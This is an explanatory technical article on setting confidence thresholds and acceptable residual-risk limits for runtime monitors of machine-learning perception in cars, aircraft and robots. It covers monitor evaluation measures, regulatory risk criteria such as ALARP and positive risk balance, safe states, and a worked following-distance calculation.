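# Setting Safe Operating Values and Confidence Thresholds for Machine-Learning Outputs at Runtime

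## What a runtime monitor does and what its threshold decides

A runtime monitor watches a running machine-learning model and accepts or rejects each of its outputs. Engineers add one where a wrong output could hurt someone, such as in self-driving cars, surgical robots, drones that have to land in a city, and aircraft that use a camera to find the runway. For each output, the monitor measures something, for instance the model's confidence or the size of the predicted value, and compares it with a threshold, the value at which acceptance switches to rejection. Setting the threshold too leniently lets wrong outputs reach the brakes or flight controls, while setting it too strictly makes the monitor reject so many outputs that the system often can't do its job.

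### Why a deployed model needs a monitor

Ordinary software follows rules that programmers wrote, whereas a machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) bases much of the case for monitors on that difference. Nobody can write a complete specification for "recognise a pedestrian", tracing a single answer back to a reason is hard, and the range of possible camera images is too large to test in full. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) states that such perception systems will never be perfect. Some errors come from the signal itself, as with a distant object in fog. Others come from what the model learned in training. For example, one system for telling bears from dogs relied heavily on snow in the background.

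Errors would matter less if the system could detect them as they happen. During testing, engineers find errors by comparing each output with a human-supplied label, but there are no labels on the road. Software testers call this the oracle problem, and according to Ferreira and colleagues, the usual answer is to record everything and label it afterwards. That helps the next version of the model but not a car that is approaching a junction now. A monitor therefore has to infer from indirect signs whether an output is correct.

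The most obvious signal for a monitor to check is the model's own confidence, but it is less reliable than it looks. Many classifiers end in a softmax, a function that rescales the raw outputs into positive numbers that sum to one. These numbers look like probabilities, but the rescaling doesn't make them accurate, and they often overstate how likely the model is to be right. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained only to tell cars from trucks. When shown a dog, it may answer "truck" with high confidence because the dog happens to have some feature that separates trucks from cars. The model has no way to answer "neither", since its scores for "car" and "truck" must add up to one.

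### One output, from camera to decision

This section and later ones use an invented example, a speed-sign reader in a car. The model takes a camera image and returns a speed limit, such as 80 km/h, with a confidence score. The monitor compares the score with its threshold and may also check that the limit is one used on road signs. If the output passes every check, the monitor accepts it and the cruise control adopts 80 km/h. If any check fails, the monitor rejects the output and the car uses a fallback, such as the last accepted limit or a request to the driver.

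A monitor can measure something other than the model's output. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, added three monitors to a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checks the aircraft's position and attitude before the model runs. The second measures the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejects images with extreme values. The third checks values from the layer just before the model's output, and rejects a detection when they fall outside the ranges that correct detections produced in training.

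Ferreira and colleagues observe that most studies stop at the point where the monitor raises a flag, so what happens after a rejection gets much less attention. The common fallbacks all have weaknesses. Handing control to a human driver is hazardous when the situation calls for a fast reaction, and emergency braking can be dangerous on a motorway. A milder response is sometimes enough. The National Academies report suggests that a vehicle unsure about an object 100 metres ahead should slow down as it approaches, which may give the camera a good enough view to resolve the uncertainty. A safe state is a condition of the whole system in which the remaining risk is acceptable. Whether a rejection leads to one depends on the fallback as much as on the monitor.

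### Four outcomes and three measures

Each output is correct or wrong, and the monitor accepts or rejects it. That gives four outcomes:

| | Monitor accepts | Monitor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output correct** | Normal operation | False alarm, counted in the availability cost |
| **Output wrong** | Missed error, counted in the residual hazard | Caught error, counted in the safety gain |

In the invented car example, a missed error occurs when the model reads a 60 sign as 80 and the monitor accepts the reading. A false alarm occurs when the model correctly reads an 80 sign and the monitor rejects the reading.

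The three measures in the table come from Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. In the simple form that Dario and colleagues use, each is a share of all outputs:

- Safety gain = (wrong and rejected) ÷ (all outputs)
- Residual hazard = (wrong and accepted) ÷ (all outputs)
- Availability cost = (correct and rejected) ÷ (all outputs)

Every wrong output counts as either safety gain or residual hazard, so the two add up to the model's error rate. The monitor can only move errors from one to the other, which leaves their sum unchanged.

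In the runway experiment, the model was wrong on 20.2 per cent of 2,212 test images, so the residual hazard without a monitor was 0.202. With all three monitors running, safety gain was 0.097, residual hazard 0.105 and availability cost 0.311. The monitors caught a little under half of the errors, but they rejected about 41 per cent of all images, roughly three quarters of which the model had handled correctly. Dario and colleagues conclude that such availability is not good enough for a safety-critical system.

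With any confidence score, changing the threshold can reduce missed errors or false alarms, but not both. Raising the threshold adds rejections and removes none, and each added rejection is either a caught error or a new false alarm. Suppose the invented sign reader gets 50 of 1,000 signs wrong. A threshold of 0.7 rejects 30 wrong readings and 40 correct ones, while a threshold of 0.9 rejects 45 wrong and 190 correct. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 therefore removes 15 missed errors and adds 150 false alarms. The number of false alarms added for each extra error caught varies from score to score.

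To reduce both missed errors and false alarms, engineers need a score that separates wrong outputs from correct ones more cleanly. For example, when each was used alone, the runway monitor on image properties and the one on the model's internal values had almost the same safety gain (0.041 and 0.040), but their availability costs were 0.150 and 0.066. The monitor on internal values caught practically the same number of errors with fewer than half the false alarms.

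The simple forms assume, often wrongly, that all errors are equally bad and that a false alarm only reduces availability. Guerin and colleagues use road signs to show how errors differ: reading a 30 limit as 20 is much less severe than reading a stop sign as a 30 limit. In their drone example, a false alarm that rejects a good landing zone can endanger people, since there may be no other zone, in which case the drone cuts its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is.

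For this reason the original definitions are more general. They compare how safe the whole system is, and how much of its mission it completes, with and without the monitor. The results can differ greatly from those of an image-by-image count. Guerin and colleagues ran 53 simulations of a car with a pedestrian detector, with faults such as smoke and sun flare in the images. Counting image by image, they found a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of only 0.065. They then counted accidents and driving time. About 15 per cent of the scenarios contained an accident, and the monitor prevented half of these accidents, but availability fell by 80 per cent. Any alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run, so a single early alarm removed nearly all of that run's driving time.

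### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Whether a monitor that rejects anything unusual works depends on three sets of inputs that people easily confuse.

The operational design domain is the set of conditions engineers designed the system to work in. The invented sign reader's domain might be public roads in one country, in all seasons, by day. The runway detector's domain includes a cone of approach positions between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, in clear daylight. Rules can check such conditions directly when a reliable sensor reports them. The National Academies report warns that a check that needs machine learning, such as recognising fog with a camera, will also make errors.

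*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives the standard definition of an out-of-distribution input as one that comes from a different distribution than the training data. Training data never cover a whole domain, so an input can be out-of-distribution and still be inside the operational design domain. A snow-dusted sign is an example if the invented reader's training photographs were all taken in summer.

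The model scope is the set of inputs *x* that a given model *f* handles correctly, meaning that *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*), where Ω(*x*) is the correct answer. The idea comes from *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022), another paper by the same research group. Retraining the model changes its scope even if the domain stays the same. Nobody can check at runtime whether an input is in the scope, because that would require the correct answer.

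An unfamiliar input can lie inside the scope if the features that the model relies on survive the change. For example, snow may cover the rim of a sign but leave the digits legible. Guérin and colleagues brightened test images for a model that was 93.7 per cent accurate on the originals. Its accuracy fell to 80.4 per cent at a brightness factor of 2 and to 37.9 per cent at a factor of 4. There is no obvious point in that decline at which the images become "out-of-distribution". A monitor that rejects inputs only because they are unfamiliar can reject many that the model handles correctly. In the runway study, simulated fog of medium strength raised the model's error rate only from 20.2 to 26.1 per cent, yet the monitor on image properties rejected nearly 79 per cent of the images, and about three quarters of those rejections were false alarms.

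Models make errors on familiar inputs for other reasons. Training reduces the average error, so a model can do well on common cases at the expense of rare ones, and some training labels are wrong. The image classifier that Guérin and colleagues examined misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it was trained on.

They also simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, using their knowledge of which test images came from outside the training distribution. Even in the most favourable setting, where the unfamiliar images showed classes that the model had no label for, this detector missed more than 7 per cent of the model's errors in most experiments. It missed more when the images were altered or maliciously manipulated.

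Guérin and colleagues conclude that engineers should judge a monitor by the wrong outputs it catches. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) similarly redefines "out-of-distribution" in terms of whether the model's predictions are reliable. This seems right for a safety monitor, since a misread sign is dangerous whether or not it resembles the training photographs.

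Checks for unfamiliar inputs can still be useful. When Dario and colleagues added the heaviest random noise to the runway images, the model was wrong on 81.6 per cent of them. The monitor on the model's internal values, which had done well on normal images, caught errors on 4.7 per cent of all images and missed errors on 76.9 per cent. The monitor on image properties missed no errors because it rejected every image, which is probably the correct behaviour for input that bad.

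### The cut-off and the risk limit

People use "threshold" for two quantities, and confusing them causes trouble. One is the cut-off on a model's output, such as a confidence of 0.9, which is an engineering setting in the score's own units. The other is the limit on acceptable risk, which is a judgement about harm and might be stated as injuries per million hours of driving. If engineers retrain the invented sign reader, a score of 0.9 may mean something different and they will have to set the cut-off again, even though the acceptable amount of harm has not changed.

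The risk limit should determine the cut-off. The National Academies report on safety engineering places hazard analysis and risk assessment before anyone specifies requirements or tunes a component. Research on monitors mostly sets cut-offs in other ways. Guérin and colleagues leave the choice of threshold aside and use the value with the best F1 score, which combines the share of errors a monitor catches with the share of its rejections that are justified. The runway detector discards its own detections below a confidence of 0.695, which Dario and colleagues chose by tuning for detection performance, as is customary. In one experiment, Guérin and colleagues set the cut-off so that the monitor would discard 30 per cent of the training data. These choices are sensible for comparing monitors under equal conditions, but they don't take harm into account.

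Part of the explanation is that it is hard to translate a harm into a cut-off. Ferreira and colleagues contrast this with an industrial robot that must not collide with a human, where the requirement translates almost directly into a rule that compares the braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle the laser measures. No such rule connects a collision to a confidence score from a camera model, and they count formulating monitoring requirements that reflect the safety analysis among the field's biggest open problems. Nobody can tell whether a cut-off of 0.695 keeps a landing aircraft within an acceptable risk until someone specifies how often the system may accept a wrong runway position.

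## Deciding how much residual risk is acceptable

Residual risk is the risk that remains after engineers have applied every protective measure. No car or aircraft is free of it, so someone has to decide how much to accept, and that decision limits how often a runtime monitor may let a wrong output through. Railways, airlines and factories had rules for this long before vehicles used machine learning, and developers of automated vehicles have borrowed most of those rules. For the same car, the most lenient rule allows roughly 300 times as many deaths as the strictest.

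Engineers usually define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) estimates it for an automated vehicle by adding up all the scenarios in the vehicle's operational design domain:

Risk = sum over scenarios of (how often the scenario occurs × probability of a crash in it × harm the crash causes)

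For a self-driving car, the residual risk from scenarios such as a child running out from behind a parked van can be added up and expressed as deaths per 100 million miles, which allows a comparison with human drivers. This total measures the risk but doesn't settle whether to accept it. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Risk acceptance* leaves that decision to the bodies that approve the system. Some of them have clear criteria, while others need a justification for the individual case.

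### As low as reasonably practicable

British employers must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The legal test comes from a 1949 case, Edwards v. National Coal Board, about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of a mine road. The Court of Appeal ruled that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave a measure out only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

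*ALARP "at a glance"*, guidance for inspectors from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, illustrates the test with two extreme cases. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate. ALARP can require a measure that costs more than its benefits are worth in money, which an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would not recommend.

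The disproportion factor is HSE's term for how many times the value of a risk reduction a company may have to spend to achieve it. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 per year, and the plant will run for 25 years. At 2003 values, which put a prevented death at £1,336,800, eliminating the risk is worth £9,283. HSE considers a factor above 10 unlikely here, so the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate the risk.

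The same test applies to the invented speed-sign reader. Suppose a second camera would cost £40 per car in a fleet of 100,000 and would prevent one death over the fleet's lifetime. The total cost of £4 million is about three times HSE's value for preventing a death. The camera would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but ALARP requires it unless the manufacturer can show that a cost three times the benefit is grossly disproportionate. HSE sets no fixed factor for gross disproportion, but expects a larger one where the risk is greater.

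Weighing costs against benefits puts no ceiling on risk, so a company could keep a very dangerous activity going if making it safer were expensive enough. HSE deals with this through a framework for the tolerability of risk. HSE issued the first version in February 1988 in response to a recommendation by Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The later version, in HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), divides an individual's yearly risk of death into three regions:

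| Yearly risk of death | How HSE treats it |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons |
| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable if the risk is ALARP |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable, though the duty to take reasonably practicable measures remains |

HSE says these figures are guidelines to interpret with common sense and that the upper limits rarely have any effect. Even in construction, the death rate in 1999/2000 was 1 in 21,438, far below the limit for workers.

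In most cases, inspectors compare the employer's precautions with established good practice instead of calculating anything. A new technology may have no established good practice, in which case HSE goes back to weighing the risk against the cost of reducing it. Engineers who want to show that a monitor on a neural network is good enough will often be in this position.

### Comparisons with risks people already accept

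Other criteria take an existing level of risk as the limit. The French rule *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB, "globally at least as good"), which railway engineers use, requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the existing one. A new train can therefore be worse in one respect if it makes up for this in another.

Positive risk balance, a similar criterion for driving, requires an automated vehicle to cause fewer deaths and injuries than a state-of-the-art vehicle with a human driver. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) reports that the criterion is attracting growing attention and that a planned standard, ISO 5083, would base its method of arguing that an automated vehicle is safe on June 2017 recommendations from a German government ethics commission. As with GAMAB, only the overall balance counts, so a fleet could pass by preventing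 many drunk-driving crashes even if it caused a few crashes that a sober driver would have avoided.

Minimum endogenous mortality starts from the death rate of the group least likely to die. The European railway standard EN 50126 puts this rate at 2 in 10,000 per year, the rate for children aged about 5 to 15. A new technical system must not add noticeably to it, and the usual limit is a twentieth of it, or 1 in 100,000 per person per year. Unlike a positive risk balance, this limit doesn't depend on how dangerous the old system was, so a new railway has to meet it even if it replaces a much more dangerous road.

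### Absence of unreasonable risk

The car industry's standards contain no numerical limit on total risk. ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctions, such as a failed sensor. ISO 21448 covers harm from a system that has no fault but isn't good enough for the situation, and a misread speed sign usually falls under this standard. Both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) reports that a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". Engineers have to look elsewhere to find out how much risk those concepts permit.

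According to Koopman and Widen, manufacturers analyse hazards one at a time and reduce each until it no longer looks unreasonable. ISO 26262 doesn't explicitly require anyone to add up the remaining risks. But if a car had 50 independent hazards, each causing 0.02 deaths per 100 million miles, each might look negligible, yet together they would cause one death per 100 million miles, which is about the average for American roads. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends summing the risks for this reason.

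### Aviation's one in a billion

American and European regulators require any catastrophic failure condition in a large passenger aircraft to be "extremely improbable". Their guidance defines this as no more than one occurrence in a billion flight hours.

The figure began as an estimate of how safe aircraft already were. Historical records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused around a tenth of them. Regulators therefore set a goal for new designs of no more than one such accident per 10 million flight hours from all system failures combined. They made the admittedly arbitrary assumption that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and allotted each one a hundredth of the allowed rate.

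In aviation, "one in a billion" is the allowance for a single failure condition, though people often quote it as the accepted risk of flying. The accepted risk from all system failures combined is 100 times higher, and that figure excludes accidents with other causes, such as pilot error.

### The same car under different criteria

These criteria are hard to compare because they use different units. *Risk Management Core* (2023) notes that one criterion may count deaths per year, another severe accidents per year, and a third may require only a positive balance. A hypothetical fleet that drives 100 million miles at an average of 30 mph can be used to put them on one scale.

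A fleet that drives 100 million miles at an average of 30 mph spends 3.33 million hours on the road. At the aviation figure of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, that would mean about 0.003 deaths if each failure killed one person. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that 16,750 people died on American roads between January and June 2026. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives a rate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, about 300 times what the aviation figure would allow.

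The limits on yearly individual risk also require assuming that each car drives 10,000 miles a year and that a single person bears all the risk from that car.

| Criterion | Original limit | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance against average US driving, early 2026 | Below the human rate | Below 1.02 |
| HSE's upper limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 per person per year | 1.0 |
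| Aviation, all system failures | 1 in 10 million hours | 0.33 |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | 1 in 100,000 per person per year | 0.1 |
| HSE's broadly acceptable level | 1 in a million per person per year | 0.01 |
| Aviation, one failure condition | 1 in a billion hours | 0.003 |

The conversions are rough. Passengers, pedestrians and people in other cars share the risk from a car, so a limit on each person's risk would permit more total deaths than the table shows. The aviation limits apply to failures, and a failure in an airliner can kill hundreds of people. The American road figure includes deaths from every cause, most of them unrelated to faulty equipment.

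The aviation limit on all system failures is therefore the better one to compare with total road deaths. It is about three times stricter than the average for American driving. The one-in-a-billion figure is closer to what an engineer might set for a single dangerous failure, such as the invented sign reader reading a 30 sign as 80.

The risk from average American driving is almost exactly at HSE's limit for the public. A fleet only slightly safer than human drivers would therefore be close to a level of risk that HSE would rule out in most industrial activities. Human driving is a lenient benchmark because people have long tolerated many road deaths.

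### What the law asks

Laws on automated vehicles mostly compare them with a good driver. UN Regulation No. 157 applies to cars that drive themselves but can ask the driver to take over, and EU Regulation 2022/1426 applies to vehicles that don't need a driver. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) found in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* that both regulations treat a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than with a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". Neither regulation defines risk.

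Both regulations allow some risk to remain. UN Regulation No. 157 concentrates on collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and allows for an automated system avoiding only some of the collisions that a competent human could not avoid. Nolte and colleagues support this approach, arguing that a law demanding absolute safety would leave developers unsure what was legal and might keep the technology off the road.

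The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles with two aims. The first is that automated vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is stricter than a comparison with the average driver, since average figures include drivers who are drunk, tired or speeding. The second is that roads should be safer overall than they would be without automated vehicles, which amounts to a positive risk balance for the whole country.

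Article 9 of the EU's AI Act applies to a wider range of high-risk systems. Providers must reduce risks until they judge both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk to be acceptable. The Act does not define an acceptable level. The EU has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Article 9 largely does not apply to cars and aircraft because the Act leaves them to their own approval laws.

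These laws mostly describe acceptable risk in words, but Annex II of EU Regulation 2022/1426 gives an indicative figure for the total risk of one death per 10 million hours of operation, based on current accident data. At 30 mph, that is 0.33 deaths per 100 million miles, about a third of the average American rate. A manufacturer can start from the EU figure to derive a monitor's threshold from the law.

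### Objections to a single number

Most developers who set a numerical limit on risk choose some form of positive risk balance. Koopman and Widen identify it as the main safety criterion that the American robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise promoted in public statements, but consider it inadequate on its own, for reasons that apply to most single-number limits.

#### Averages hide who bears the risk

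A low average risk can hide a high risk to a few people. In the late 1990s, gas supply incidents killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Britain each year, which is below the level that HSE treats as broadly acceptable. But some of those incidents happened because landlords had skipped cheap safety checks, endangering their tenants, who were often young. HSE took enforcement action despite the low average.

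Koopman and Widen raise a similar concern about robotaxis in San Francisco. Of 74 incidents that the city's fire department reported, 11 happened in or around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. Some concentration is to be expected there, because the district is also one of the busiest areas in the country for emergency calls, but a city-wide average would not reveal that concentration.

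Regulators can limit the risk to each person or group as well as the average risk. HSE's upper limits already work this way, since no benefit to others normally justifies exceeding them. A city could set separate limits for pedestrians, passengers and individual districts. However, smaller groups have fewer accidents, so it takes longer to find out whether a fleet is meeting the limit for each of them.

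#### Lives saved may not offset new kinds of harm

Automated vehicles can hurt people in ways that human drivers seldom do. Koopman and Widen describe a case in which another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard but still hit the person. After stopping, the robotaxi lost track of the pedestrian and pulled over, dragging the victim underneath. Preventing a crash elsewhere does not help that pedestrian, and most people would want the company to fix the fault regardless of its overall safety record.

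Robotaxis can cause harm without crashing. In the 74 San Francisco incidents, they interfered with emergency crews. A robotaxi that stops because it can't handle a situation safely sometimes holds up an ambulance or fire engine, yet the stop would count as a success if we measured only collisions. Nobody has definitively shown that any of these incidents injured someone, but they delayed crews and took up their time.

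Developers can answer part of this objection by counting more kinds of harm. Nolte and colleagues point out that the usual definition of risk already allows this, because "harm" can include lost mobility or broken traffic laws as well as injuries. A total could then include an estimate of the harm from delayed ambulances.

This doesn't deal with the dragged pedestrian, since a manufacturer can still point to a larger total to excuse a specific fault. ALARP handles that case better. If a manufacturer could stop its cars from moving off when they have lost track of an injured person, it would have to do so unless the cost was grossly disproportionate, however many lives the fleet had saved. American regulation has a similar effect, because NHTSA can demand a recall over a particular defect or pattern of accidents and has not historically considered whether the vehicle is safer than human drivers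 on balance.

#### The human baseline is contested

Whether a system is "safer than a human driver" depends on which drivers and roads it is compared with. The American average covers highways, rural roads and all kinds of weather, while a robotaxi fleet may work in only one city. The average also includes reckless and impaired driving, which NHTSA names among the leading causes of traffic deaths, so a sober, careful driver is a stricter standard.

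The average also changes from year to year. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) reports a fall from 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024 to 1.10 in 2025. A vehicle with a rate of 1.15 would have been safer than the average driver in 2024 but not in 2025. The rate also depends on which months are counted. The estimate for the first half of 2025 was 1.05, lower than for the whole year, so the 1.02 for early 2026 should be compared with that figure.

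The right comparison may sometimes be with public transport rather than human driving. Koopman and Widen note that public transport is far safer than cars. If robotaxis draw most of their passengers from buses and trains, deaths could rise even if each robotaxi is as safe as a human-driven car.

The usual approach is to fix the baseline before any results come in, match it to the roads and conditions where the fleet will drive, and require a margin. This prevents a developer from choosing whichever comparison looks best. However, the legal standard is a careful and competent driver, while the available statistics describe the average driver. Any death rate for careful and competent drivers is therefore an estimate that others can dispute.

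#### Acceptance is a public decision

According to the National Academies report, engineers can calculate a risk but have no special authority to decide that other people should bear it, and deciding what risk is tolerable requires a dialogue among engineers, companies, regulators and the public. The acceptable level of risk also changes with time and setting. The Wright brothers accepted far more danger than an airline passenger would today. Junietz, Steininger and Winner (2018) conclude that the acceptable risk from automated driving varies with the group concerned and the share of vehicles on the road that are automated.

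Public reactions to risk don't always follow the statistics. In 1993, four young people died in a canoeing accident at Lyme Bay in England. The historical risk of death from such activities was low, and Britain normally reserved licensing for much more dangerous ones. A public consultation nevertheless supported licensing companies that run adventure activities, and the government introduced a scheme in 1996.

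This objection is to engineers choosing the number by themselves, and it doesn't settle whether there should be a number. HSE's criteria for accidents that kill many people at once came out of a public process. Parliament discussed the risk from industrial plants on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, and after improvements ministers judged it just tolerable. HSE then used that level of risk as a reference point for other major industrial sites.

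### Redefining safety, and the case for keeping a number

Koopman and Widen propose redefining a safe system as one that meets all of its safety constraints, which are limits that stakeholders place on its risk or on other aspects of its behavior. Doing well on one constraint doesn't make up for failing another. One constraint can be a limit on total deaths. Others might forbid a vehicle from breaking traffic laws, concentrating risk on a vulnerable group or driving outside its operational design domain.

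They also broaden the definition of risk to the probability of a loss, or of a pattern of losses, combined with how much the consequences matter to stakeholders. Losses include injuries to animals and "negative societal externalities", such as blocked emergency services. Nolte and colleagues agree that safety involves more than physical injury, but they aren't convinced that this requires a new term. They think existing definitions of risk are already broad enough, and that adding "loss" mostly moves the complexity from one word to another.

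The proposal to have several constraints matters more than the disagreement over terms. Separate constraints address the objections about unfair distribution and new kinds of harm more directly than any single total could, but they can conflict. A car that has to cross a solid line to let an ambulance through can't obey both the rule about road markings and the rule about emergency vehicles, so someone still has to decide which takes priority.

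A numerical limit is worth keeping among the constraints because engineers need one to set a monitor's threshold and outsiders can use it to check the claim that a system is safe. For example, they can compare a company's promise of fewer than 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles with the actual death rate. If the company promises only "no unreasonable risk", it can decide after an accident that the risk was reasonable.

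A limit on acceptable risk also helps prevent excessive caution. Nolte and colleagues warn that an overly cautious vehicle sacrifices mobility. If nobody has specified how much safety is enough, a monitor that rejects nearly every output will always look safer than one that accepts more.

HSE warns that numerical estimates of risk can mislead when used alone, because they depend on the quality of the model and the data. Its checklist mentions inputs that are uncertain by a factor of three or more. If the estimated risk is half the limit but uncertain by a factor of three, the actual risk may well exceed the limit. It is therefore sensible to keep the estimate below the numerical target by a margin, and to use the target alongside rules about who bears the risk and which faults are unacceptable.

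Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, mostly don't set such a ceiling. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) instead set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. An example is the ability to give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. Developers can test for an ability before releasing a model, but the probability of an attack is harder to estimate because it also depends on who uses the model, what they intend and how well other defences work, and there is little accident history to draw on. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), argue that limits on risk would be more principled. Because risk estimates are so unreliable, they recommend using those limits to help set capability thresholds and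 basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

### Deciding to release a vehicle

Waymo's guidelines, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), show how a developer can combine numerical estimates with other requirements. Before Waymo releases each new version of its driving software, reviewers assess the residual risk of putting it on the road. They consider the predicted risk of collisions, the results of collision-avoidance tests, cybersecurity, and the safety of the underlying hardware and software. The guidelines also cover who makes the final decision and how.

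This goes further than the positive risk balance that Koopman and Widen found in Waymo's public messaging. A release candidate that would cause fewer injuries than human drivers could still be held back over a security flaw. The approach resembles setting several constraints, although the company itself judges whether a release meets them. Outsiders can read the criteria but would need the underlying evidence to check a particular decision.

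## Defining the safe state and the safe operating region

Once someone has set a limit on risk, engineers can work out which system conditions stay within it. In *Safeguarding autonomous systems*, Müller, Jung and colleagues describe safety under IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, as reducing risk to a tolerable residual level. A safe state is likewise one in which the residual risk is acceptable. When a monitor rejects an output, the system needs a safe state to enter and a safe way to reach it.

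No state is free of risk. A parked car can roll away, and another driver can run into it. How safe a state is also depends on the surroundings. A stationary car is safe in a parking bay, much less safe in a motorway lane at night, and in great danger on a level crossing. Time matters too, because a car stopped in a traffic lane for ten minutes is exposed to far more passing traffic than one stopped there for ten seconds.

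In the invented speed-sign example, the simplest response to a rejected reading is to keep the last accepted limit. That is probably fine on an open road with a limit of 80 km/h, but if the rejected sign was a 30 sign at the edge of a village, the car goes through the village at 80. Slowing to 30 after every rejection would prevent this, but on the motorway lorries would come up behind the slow car. Neither response leads to a safe state everywhere, so the engineers have to specify where each one applies, perhaps using the road type from a map.

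### Systems that can stop and systems that can't

The safe state is easy to define for a warehouse robot on a level floor. The robot brakes, cuts power to its motors and waits for someone to come. A false alarm interrupts work for a few minutes, so engineers can set a strict threshold.

An aircraft can't shut down in flight. Its safe state is controlled flight towards a runway, so some part of the system has to keep flying it. A ventilator that breathes for a patient can't switch off either, because the patient would stop breathing. If a learned model adjusts the ventilator and a monitor rejects its output, the machine could fall back to a fixed breathing pattern and alert the staff. Engineers call such systems fail-operational because they must keep working after a failure, whereas a fail-safe system can shut down.

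Fallbacks in fail-operational systems often work only for a limited time or number of attempts. A pilot who loses sight of the runway can climb away and try again, but might have enough fuel for only two more attempts. A monitor that rejects correct runway detections uses up those attempts, so its false alarms add risk, as they do for a drone looking for somewhere to land.

Some robots that seem able to stop can't always do so safely. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other physical systems that use AI, gives the examples of robots that are balancing, bearing a load or touching something. A two-legged robot that cuts its power falls over, possibly onto someone nearby. The survey concludes that no response is safe in every situation and that the right one depends on the task.

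Cars fall somewhere in between because they can stop, but usually among other vehicles. SAE J3016, the car industry's standard vocabulary for automated driving, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable stopped state that an automated vehicle seeks when it can't continue its trip. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, warns that the term overstates how safe this state is. A car can reach a minimal risk condition without being in a safe state, since the risk doesn't have to be the lowest available and safety is outside J3016's stated scope.

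### Limits on measurable variables

Because a monitor can't measure risk directly, engineers translate acceptable risk into limits on variables it can measure, such as speed, distance, position, temperature or image brightness. The combinations of values within these limits form the safe operating region.

Following another car is a good example because the physics is simple. In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules. One rule gives the minimum distance that a car must keep from the car in front:

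*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² ÷ 2*b* − *u*² ÷ 2*c*

Here *v* is the speed of the rear car and *u* the speed of the front car. The rear car responds after time *t*, and in the worst case it accelerates at *a* until then. It then brakes at *b* or harder. The front car brakes no harder than *c*. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance. The rear car therefore stops just behind the front car even if the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is speeding up, and the rear car then brakes only as hard as the rule requires.

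Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s², and the front car may brake at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s before it brakes. The front car needs 25 metres to stop. If the rear car brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 55.1 metres, and the minimum distance is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres. The table repeats the calculation for other assumptions about the rear car's brakes.

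| Assumed braking of the rear car | Rear car's total stopping distance | Minimum following distance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 83.8 m | 58.8 m |
| 4 m/s² | 65.4 m | 40.4 m |
| 6 m/s² | 47.0 m | 22.0 m |
| 8 m/s² | 37.8 m | 12.8 m |

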